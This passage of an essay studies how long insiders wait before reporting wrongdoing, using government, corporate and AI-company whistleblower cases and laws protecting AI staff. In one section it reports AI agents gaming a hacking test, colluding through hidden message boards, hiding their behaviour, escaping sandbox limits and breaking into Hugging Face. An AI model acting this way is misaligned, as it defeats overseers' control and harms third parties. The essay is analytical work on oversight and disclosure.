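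Hong's own role is also in dispute. In August 2026, another special counsel charged him, Cho and two other officials with taking part in the insurrection, according to NewsTomato's *종합특검, 조태용·홍장원 등 4명 기소…국정원 지휘부 내란 가담 혐의* (2026). Hong allegedly told staff to set up contacts with military counterintelligence and the police after the declaration. He had denied the accusations when prosecutors questioned him in June, according to Herald Business' *First probe of former Joint Chiefs chairman since arrest warrant rejected*. Whatever the court decides, people close enough to a plot to receive its orders may have done something they could be prosecuted for. That risk will lead some to keep quiet and others to hurry to give their side first.

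The complaint about Donald Trump's call with Ukraine took longer to reach outsiders. On 25 July 2019, Trump pressed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. About a dozen White House officials listened. The next day, one of them, visibly shaken, described the call to an intelligence officer, who then wrote down what the official had said.

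The week after Trump's call with Ukraine's leader, the officer sent an anonymous and rather vague accusation to the CIA's chief lawyer, according to Hot Air's *WH knew of whistleblower's allegations soon after Trump's call With Ukraine leader* (2019). After learning that several other people had raised concerns, the lawyer telephoned a White House lawyer. The president's staff therefore knew of the accusation before the officer had filed a formal complaint. WGBH's *How the White House and the DOJ learned about the whistleblower* (2019) describes how the allegations also reached the Justice Department while the complaint was still private.

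The officer grew worried about how the CIA was handling the matter and approached an aide to the House Intelligence Committee, according to FactCheck.org's *Schiff Wrong on Whistleblower Contact*. This was the first external report, though the aide heard only "the very bare contours" of the allegations, a committee official said in Anchorage Daily News' *Whistleblower sought guidance from Schiff's panel before filing complaint* (2019). The aide advised the officer to find a lawyer and go to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside the government. On 12 August, 18 days after the call, the officer filed a complaint with the inspector general for the intelligence agencies.

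The response then took more than twice as long as the reporting. The inspector general had 14 days by law to decide whether the complaint was credible, and used all of them. The acting director of national intelligence then had seven days from the inspector general's letter of 26 August to send the complaint to Congress (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). The acting director withheld it because Justice Department lawyers had concluded that it fell outside the law on urgent concerns. On 9 September, the inspector general told lawmakers about the complaint and the acting director's refusal to hand it over, according to a timeline by Fortune (2019). The House committee published the complaint on 26 September, nine weeks after the call and more than three weeks after the deadline for sending it to Congress.

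Eighteen days also understates the wait, because the call was not the first sign. In the complaint, reproduced in Tri States Public Radio's *READ* (2019), the officer described hearing from more than half a dozen officials over four months. They mentioned the sudden recall of the US ambassador to Ukraine around 29 April, and from mid-May several of them worried that the president's personal lawyer was bypassing the usual process for national security decisions. Measured from late April, the wait before the formal complaint was about 15 weeks. Those earlier reports did not persuade the officer to file, but they probably made the account of the call easier to believe.

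People still disagree about whether the officer was too slow or too hasty. Tom Tripp, a management professor at Washington State University, argued that the time spent gathering facts made the complaint more credible and helped to get it published. In April 2026, the intelligence director's office (ODNI) made the opposite case in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump*. This hostile account from Trump's own administration stresses that the officer had no first-hand knowledge of the call and had concealed the contact with Congress from investigators. It also quotes a supervisor who disliked learning of the complaint so late. But the White House's own record of the call, released on 25 September 2019, confirmed that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Biden.

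Also in April 2026, nearly seven years after the complaint, the intelligence director's office asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the whistleblower and the former inspector general, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ODNI sends criminal referrals to DOJ for ex-IG, whistleblower tied to Trump*. A future whistleblower would have to consider how the next administration might respond, as well as the current one.

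### Internal reports that worked

Between October and December 2003, soldiers at Abu Ghraib, a US military prison in Iraq, abused detainees and photographed one another doing it. Joseph Darby, a military policeman, found the photographs on a disc in January 2004, according to ABC 17 News. He gave a disc to an Army investigator on 13 January, so if that account is right, he waited at most 12 days before reporting the abuse.

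According to the official *Chronology of Investigations* (2004), the Army began a criminal investigation the day after Darby handed over the pictures, and a general told reporters about it on 16 January. But the story attracted little attention until 28 April, when the television programme *60 Minutes II* broadcast the pictures. Journalists had known about the investigation for more than three months but had lacked this evidence.

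Darby was also far from the first to know. At least ten weeks passed between the earliest abuse and his report, and the soldiers who took part or stood by could have reported it during that time. Eleven were later convicted. Outsiders had also tried to raise the alarm about the treatment of Iraqi detainees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Early Warnings Missed*, one group presented its findings to an Army representative on 3 January, but it did not have the photographs.

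The fraud at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, was much harder to see. A committee of WorldCom's board found that the company had understated its line costs, which are the fees it paid to use other companies' networks, and exaggerated its revenue (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*). Accountants had hidden billions of dollars of line costs by recording them as investments.

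In late May 2002, a small team led by Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, found unexplained accounting entries. On 11 June, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee the next day. Within a week, the company's controller had admitted that he could not justify the entries. On 25 June, WorldCom announced that it would restate its results for 2001 and the first quarter of 2002, according to a University of New Mexico teaching case.

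Cooper's case took four weeks to go from a puzzling entry to a public announcement, half the rough estimate of eight weeks for an accounting matter with one internal attempt. She had advantages that most witnesses lack. Investigating was her job, so asking for records didn't look like disloyalty, and the audit committee could overrule Sullivan. If the committee had sided with him, she would have had to start again with a regulator.

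Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, two of the accountants who made the false entries, had known far longer. They objected when their superiors first asked them to disguise costs in October 2000, and both considered resigning, but Sullivan reassured them that the adjustments would be temporary. They stayed, made more entries in later quarters, and kept silent. The announcement came about 20 months after their first objections, and both later pleaded guilty to fraud. Cooper, who had weaker evidence than they did, went to the audit committee after two weeks.

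### Reports that came late or changed little

Theranos, a California company, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz joined in September 2013 and came to suspect that the company was cheating on the accuracy checks that laboratories must pass. He raised his doubts with the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, early in 2014. In March, he wrote under a false name to New York's health department, where an official confirmed that what he described would break the rules. He resigned in April, after he sent Holmes a more detailed email and her deputy replied with contempt.

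Shultz waited at most about six months before reporting outside the company. The public learned of the problems only in October 2015, when *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation for which he was a source. Most of the time between his first doubts and that article passed after he had first reported externally. Writing to New York sooner would have made little difference unless the department had done more with his letter.

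Erika Cheung, a colleague who shared his doubts, also resigned in April 2014, but did not write to the federal laboratory regulator until September 2015, 17 months later. In the meantime, patients received unreliable results. Lawyers for Theranos had threatened to sue Cheung before she wrote to the regulator, but she reported anyway. Rothschild and Miethe similarly found that retaliation often made the whistleblowers they interviewed more determined.

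Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend billions of dollars of FTX customers' money, and insiders who knew about it kept working for him. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that she had prepared misleading balance sheets for a lender in June 2022. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he learned how much Alameda owed FTX that September and confronted Bankman-Fried, but stayed, partly because he feared that leaving would bring the company down.

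Neither Singh nor Ellison went to a regulator. On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk described the contents of a leaked Alameda balance sheet, and customers soon rushed to withdraw their money. On 9 November, another executive, Ryan Salame, told the Bahamian securities regulator that customers' assets had gone to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy two days later. Salame's is the earliest clearly dated external report of the misuse of deposits, although whoever leaked the balance sheet may also have been an insider. By early November, Singh had known about the misuse for about two months and Ellison for at least five.

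Singh's fear of causing a collapse was reasonable, because the money was missing and any disclosure would have started a run. But that fear would have been just as good a reason to wait on any other day. An employee who thinks that exposing a plot would destroy a company, or give an advantage to a rival country, could keep putting off a report for the same reason.

### What the fast cases share

Four circumstances might explain why some of these people reported quickly: the wrongdoing was a single unmistakable act, they had documents in hand, they could go to someone whose job was to receive such reports, and their colleagues agreed that something was wrong.

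| Case | Single clear act | Evidence in hand | Obvious recipient | Colleagues who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Handwritten notes | Parliamentary committee | Unclear |
| Ukraine call | Mostly | Own memo, no transcript | Inspector general | Yes |
| Abu Ghraib | Yes | Photographs | Army investigators | Unclear |
| WorldCom (Cooper) | No | Accounting records | Audit committee | Yes |
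| Theranos | No | Test data | State and federal regulators | Yes |
| FTX (Singh and Ellison) | Yes, once the debt was known | Internal accounts | Regulators | Yes, but they were implicated too |

Cases with a clear act fit the pattern best. An order to arrest the opposition or a photograph of a beaten prisoner leaves little to work out, so the judgment stage is short. Shultz and Cooper had to piece together many small irregularities. In terms of the earlier calculation, Hong received in one evening a clue that multiplied the odds of wrongdoing a hundredfold, while Shultz collected weaker clues for months. An act that seems clear to one person may not seem clear to another. According to ODNI, one of the Ukraine whistleblower's sources told investigators that the president's purpose "became clear" only "in hindsight". FTX is the main exception to the pattern, since Singh understood what he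 had found and still didn't report it.

Whether people had documents does little to predict how soon they reported. The insiders in the two slowest cases had plenty, while Hong had only his notes. Those notes exist in four versions, and Yoon's lawyers dispute their accuracy. The Ukraine whistleblower had never seen a transcript. Documents had more influence on the response to a report. Darby's photographs led to a criminal investigation within a day, and their broadcast caused an international scandal.

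Everyone who reported quickly had an obvious place to report, but so did some who reported slowly or not at all. Cho, for example, had a legal duty to report to parliament, and Ellison and Singh could have called any of several regulators. It seems to matter more whether the recipient is independent of the wrongdoer. The Ukraine whistleblower first reported to the CIA, which told the White House, whereas Cooper reported to directors who could dismiss Sullivan. The recipient also needs the power and the will to act, as Shultz's letter to New York shows.

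Agreement among colleagues helped in some cases, but Darby and Hong seem to have acted without it. Knowing that colleagues also know can even make it easier to stay silent. At FTX, the few people who knew were friends who had all taken part, and each could see the others continuing.

That points to a fifth feature, whether the insider took part in the wrongdoing. Darby, Cooper and the Ukraine whistleblower had no part in what they reported. Vinson, Normand, Ellison and Singh did, and once they had first gone along, reporting became more dangerous for them. Hong may be an exception, if the charges against him are true. In a covert power grab, the engineers who grant the unusual access would be in Vinson's position, while a colleague who happened to notice the missing logs would be in Darby's. The colleague might report sooner but would start with much less information, unless one of the engineers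 confided in them, as the White House official confided in the Ukraine whistleblower.

These comparisons can suggest explanations but can't test them properly, because the six cases were deliberately selected from famous affairs and all came to light. Suppose insiders at 1,000 organizations learn of grave wrongdoing, and outsiders hear about it within a month in 20 cases, later in 180 and never in 800. Anyone who picks six well-documented affairs has to pick from the 200 that outsiders heard about. A writer looking for speed could easily include four of the 20 quick ones, and two-thirds of the selection would then show a delay of under a month, although the true share is 2%.

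The features have the same weakness. If witnesses in the 800 silent cases were just as likely to have seen a single clear act, seeing one would not be what makes people report quickly. Still, the cases of Hong and the Ukraine whistleblower show that officials can report a president to outsiders within days or weeks, even at risk to their careers.

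## Dated cases from AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports insiders at AI companies and connects them with lawyers. In March 2026 it published a collection of whistleblower cases, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026). AIWI looked for every known case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. From these it chose cases about AI safety risks or frontier AI companies, and has published 22 so far. It invited the whistleblowers to review their entries but did not ask the companies for comment, so the accounts probably favour the insiders.

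Six of the 22 cases have named insiders:

| Insider | Company | Year given by AIWI | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | 2018 | Inside, then outside |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | 2020 | Inside, then outside |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | 2021 onwards | Inside, then outside |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook (now Meta) | 2022 | Outside |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | 2024 | Inside, then outside |
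| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" group | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2024 | Outside |

Four of the six insiders started internally and went outside when that failed. AIWI concludes that internal reporting is usually the first step, which matches the British advice line's files. But six cases are too few to rule out the even split that Beri and Baker found. If half of all such insiders started internally, about a third of random samples of six would include at least four who did.

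The other 16 cases are anonymous. They come from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI and date from March 2025 to February 2026, an average of more than one a month. Insiders at these companies evidently do talk to outsiders, but nobody can measure how long they waited without knowing who they are or when they noticed something. One hint about timing comes from the three cases about military or government use of AI, in which people raised concerns only after the contract or deployment was under way.

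Even for the named cases, AIWI gives only the year, which is not precise enough to measure a delay in weeks. Its year for Haugen is also too late, since *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories from her documents in September 2021. The dates have to come from press coverage and the insiders' own letters.

### Google and Microsoft

In spring 2017, Google started work on Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would hide results the Chinese government had banned. A few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. The news site The Intercept exposed the project on 1 August 2018, about 16 months after the work began, using internal documents and an insider's account.

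Dragonfly is the case here that most resembles a secret plan by a company's leaders. If 300 people knew about it throughout, that would be one known disclosure in about 4,800 person-months. Fewer people probably knew at first, and many of those involved may have seen nothing wrong with the project. Still, having a few hundred witnesses did not guarantee a quick leak. It is not known how long the person who disclosed the project waited, because that person may have joined it late.

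After the story was published, other employees acted much faster. By 16 August, about 1,400 had signed a letter asking for more say over the ethics of their work. Poulson, a research scientist who had not worked on Dragonfly, objected internally and resigned at the end of August. He explained his reasons to The Intercept in mid-September, about six weeks after he could first have read about the project. That is close to the rough estimate of five weeks for someone who first tries once to raise the concern internally.

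Jones's delay depends on which report one counts. On 1 December 2023, he found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. On 14 December, he posted an open letter about the flaw on LinkedIn, but took it down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to members of Congress and his state's attorney general at the end of January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board on 6 March.

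Jones went public in a LinkedIn post after 13 days, having first tried two companies, and spent the next three months looking for somebody who would act. The delay would be 96 days if measured to the March letters, which received the most attention. According to AIWI, he still works at Microsoft.

Gebru's case was also quick, because she was the target of the decision she objected to. In November 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. On 2 December, she announced that Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She did not have to discover the decision and had little to work out, whereas an insider would first have to detect a covert plot.

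### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told employees and the board in April but chose not to tell the public, according to Tom's Hardware. They reasoned that the hacker had not stolen any information about customers or partners. According to Newser, they did not tell federal law enforcement either, because they suspected a private individual rather than a foreign government.

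The public learned of the breach from *The New York Times* in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did. Some employees had worried that China could steal the company's technology just as easily, and one manager wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to prevent such thefts. OpenAI later fired the manager but denied that the security concerns were the reason. The staff may have stayed silent for so long partly because the executives had spoken to them openly. An employee who hears about a problem from the chief executive, along with a reason for keeping it private, may assume that somebody is dealing with it.

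OpenAI's exit agreements stayed out of the press for at least a year. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Company documents with the signature of the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave OpenAI this power over the shares from April 2023, and the news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman said he had not known about the threat, and OpenAI dropped it within about a week.

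Everyone who signed the agreements had a strong reason to keep quiet, so disclosure depended on someone who had not signed. Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing, and Vox's article appeared about a month later. The agreements had been in use for much longer, but the first person free to discuss them did not wait long.

In the "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned of serious risks from AI and asked companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. They did not accuse anyone of a specific act, so there is no date from which to measure a delay. The same is true of most critical resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, publicly criticized the company's priorities two days after announcing his resignation in May 2024, but he wrote that he had disagreed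 with its leaders for quite some time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The incident produced the most exact record so far of what staff at a frontier AI company noticed, and when. It is not a case of insiders hiding a plot, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company.

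That record comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's internal network, although they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, they had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and saw agents going online without permission.

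On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They repaired Artifactory, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

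Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were involved. OpenAI realized this on 20 July, after a new alert the day before, and told Hugging Face and then the public.

| What OpenAI staff had noticed | Date | Days until Hugging Face announced the break-in | Days until OpenAI disclosed its role |
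|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on the message board, and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 51 | 56 |
| Suspicious network activity during a test | 27 June | 19 | 24 |
| Administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | 5 July | 11 | 16 |
| Unusual activity on internal systems | 19 July | Already public | 2 |

OpenAI looks either very slow or very fast, depending on the row. The two days in the last row count only the time after staff understood what had happened, while the 56 days include the weeks when various people each knew part of it. In May, 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, an employee could have told an outsider that agents were escaping their restrictions. No insider is publicly known to have done so.

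Most of the delay seems to have arisen at the judgment stage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July were not aware of what the internal team had seen in late May. The on-call staff in June knew about the message board but did not think it dangerous enough to end a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Stronger whistleblower protection would not have helped people who did not think there was anything to report.

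On 6 July 2026, the day after finding the compromise, OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Security teams have a standard procedure for reporting such flaws to the maker, so nobody had to decide whether to be disloyal. No equally familiar procedure existed then for reporting that a company's agents had begun to cooperate in secret.

The agents also worked much faster than the people watching them. They got from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood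 Research, an AI safety organization. If insiders used agents like these to seize power, even a report within two days of the first alarm could be too late.

METR's report is little help in checking who knew what in May. Its investigators first entered OpenAI's offices on 29 July, eight days after the company's disclosure, and spent six days there. The agreed scope excluded the training incidents in May and the company's own response, as Greenblatt (2026) also explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

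The evidence that a team noticed the message board on 26 May therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The company had little reason to invent an embarrassing early warning, but it may have missed an earlier one, since agents had first written an unauthorized file to Artifactory on 20 April. Outsiders learned that the team had noticed the board only when OpenAI published its report on 26 August, three months later.

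People began talking to reporters sooner than that. By 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, three journalists had reported, citing sources, that the company had not noticed the hack for a week (iTnews, *Weekly Security Wrap*, 2026). The sources could have worked at OpenAI, at Hugging Face or for investigators. If any were OpenAI employees, they spoke quickly, but only after the company had made the incident public.

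### The incident that outsiders found first

While OpenAI was explaining the break-in, it had not told the public about another incident. From mid-May, its agents had used DseWiki, a quiet German-language website for programmers, as a second message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of which gave tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour.

Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. They gave their findings to Reuters, whose 4 September story Geo News ran under the title *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face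 affair.

The researchers found signs that someone at the company had known even earlier. According to tbreak, activity on the wiki dropped after visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 June. The researchers took this to mean that employees had discovered the agents and stopped them. If so, the Reuters story came 75 days after that discovery. The visits don't show how many people at the company knew, though, and senior officials may have heard only after the July break-in, at most about six weeks before the story.

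OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the story, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. That is a reasonable point about a company's duties, and it may also help explain the employees' silence, since staff who believe an event is another example of a known problem have little reason to risk their jobs over it.

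Reuters' sources had probably seen more than a routine example. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into the wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that some of the sources were employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Reuters used the broader description "people familiar with the matter", which could include contractors or advisers.

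If Nolan is right, these employees are the first insiders known to have told outsiders about the wiki. They may have contacted Reuters themselves, or reporters may have called them to check what the researchers had found. Confirming a story that will appear anyway is easier than starting one. In Lee and Suen's terms, they would be people who wait to report until somebody else has, except that the first report came from researchers who had no job at OpenAI to lose.

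Outsiders could find the messages because the agents had written them on a public website. The wiki's moderator had noticed something in June and begun deleting pages. Within hours of the Reuters story, a German researcher used an AI agent to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. The group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A secret loyalty planted in a model during training would leave no such public record, so outsiders would depend much more on an insider to report it.

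More incidents emerged later in September. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had got into non-public areas of an Australian government website with statistics on medical spending, according to the AI Incident Database. *The New York Times* reported it 14 weeks later, on 23 September, and published a story about US government websites two days after that. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Altman as saying of the company's disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked". Koch wrote the commentary with two other critics of OpenAI, and Koch and one of the others help AI whistleblowers.

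| Incident | Earliest sign that OpenAI staff knew | When the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in training | About 26 May | August | OpenAI |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | 21 June | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Australian statistics website | Not public | 23 September | *The New York Times* |

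No insider is known to have been the first to tell the public about any of the four cases. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The public heard about those incidents from the companies too.

### What regulators may have known

An employee could have reported any of these incidents to a regulator without the public ever learning of the report. The European Commission, for example, confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki incident from OpenAI, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. If the wiki incident counted as serious and OpenAI had met a 15-day deadline from 21 June, the Commission would have known by 6 July, two months before the public.

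That report came from the company, but a tip from an employee would have been at least as confidential. So the lack of a known whistleblower is good evidence that no warning led to prompt public exposure, but much weaker evidence that nobody gave a warning.

Lawmakers do not seem to have heard about the wiki from an insider before the story broke. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI with questions about its security incidents. He and his colleague Pat Ryan had asked whether the company knew of other cases like Hugging Face, and Ryan says it refused to answer. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient two days later. During those three weeks, any employee who knew about the wiki could have written to a politician who was asking for that information. Neither Casar nor Ryan mentioned hearing from an employee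 when the story broke, though they might have kept quiet to protect a source.

### General warnings and specific disclosures

AI company staff talk much more freely about their general fears, sometimes under their own names. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote on social media that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The same month, Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models increasingly detect when people are watching them.

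On 24 November, Axios published an article about the divide between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. It drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the companies' internal discussions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Some of those people thought the companies should stop training new models for now. They talked even though OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The three researchers dispute the accusation.

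The interviews don't show how quickly anyone came forward. The people quoted were worried about unreleased models in general, and that worry can build over years. The "more than 20 interviews" may not all have been with current employees, because former staff and executives can also be familiar with internal discussions.

A specific disclosure is easier to trace than a general warning because fewer people know the information. Thousands of people could say that AI is advancing too fast, but perhaps only five know that someone switched off the logs for a particular training run. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that searches internal messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. Very few people would know about a covert power grab, so an engineer who knows the logs were switched off could have good reason to hesitate, even if colleagues criticize the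 company openly.

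## Protections, penalties and reporting channels for AI company staff

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, giving staff at AI companies another reason to hesitate before sharing concerns outside the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

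OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

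The researchers say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to Koch, Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported the mistake within minutes. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared how the company had talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

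Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the investigation's findings. Nobody has said that the three reported wrongdoing to a regulator, so their dismissal doesn't show what would happen to someone who did. But it may discourage colleagues from talking to outside evaluators whichever account is right, because people whose work involved such contacts lost their jobs in a dispute over how to handle information.

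The earlier calculation about evidence suggests how much this fear could matter. Suppose the engineer with the missing logs considers a false report and silence about a real plot equally bad, and being fired three-quarters as bad as either. If a true report carries a 20% risk of being fired, the engineer should report once the probability of wrongdoing passes 54%. If the risk is 80%, the threshold is 71%. If one clue arrives each week and triples the odds of wrongdoing, the engineer reports after three weeks at the lower risk and four at the higher.

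### Shares, confidentiality and trust

Employees can lose shares as well as their salary. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in shares at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. OpenAI dropped that threat, but employees who lose their jobs usually still forfeit shares they have not yet earned. This can delay reporting, because an engineer who will receive a large block of shares in six weeks has a reason to stay silent until then, and perhaps another reason when the next block is due.

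In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares. These figures don't measure how many concerns go unreported, since someone who says nothing in a meeting may tell a manager the next day. Doubt about a product's accuracy is also very different from evidence of a plot, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of frontier AI companies.

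Confidentiality rules add to the risk. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), Google DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding restrictions on what they can tell the public. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* identifies the restrictions as non-disclosure agreements. British law makes such agreements void where they would prevent a legally protected disclosure, but employees may not know which disclosures qualify, so even an unenforceable agreement can delay someone by a week while they look for a lawyer.

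Staff also worry that their employer will identify them, for instance with a tool like the one OpenAI built to trace leaks. AIWI advises people to contact it from a personal device on a private network. It offers encrypted messaging and a form accessible through Tor, which hides a user's location.

The best evidence on trust in internal channels comes from interviews with current and former insiders. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which fits ECI's finding that the most common forms of retaliation are mild. The interviews took place before the October dismissals and can't show how common these views are.

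AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey, open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. The announced topics include people's awareness of concerns, how companies evaluate them, the available channels and the barriers to speaking up, but not how long people waited. AIWI checks whether respondents are genuine by asking about details only insiders would know, but the survey may still attract people who already have a concern.

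### What the law protects

The main laws and proposals differ in whose reports they protect and what those people may report.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whose reports it protects | What they may report | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the state's frontier AI law | Attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate |
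| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nobody's | Not applicable, as only companies must report | Not applicable |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channel, national authorities, EU AI Office and, under some conditions, the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Employees, and contractors in a later version | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers, and security vulnerabilities | Government officials and people inside the company |

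SB 53 protects the narrowest group of employees. An engineer who works on training runs and has no safety duties may not count as a covered employee. That engineer can still use an older California law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) lists that law and a similar New York statute among the grounds on which dismissed staff could sue.

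New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report incidents to the state, but legislators dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Employees in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, which Sayidali and colleagues single out because it covers dangers as well as violations of law.

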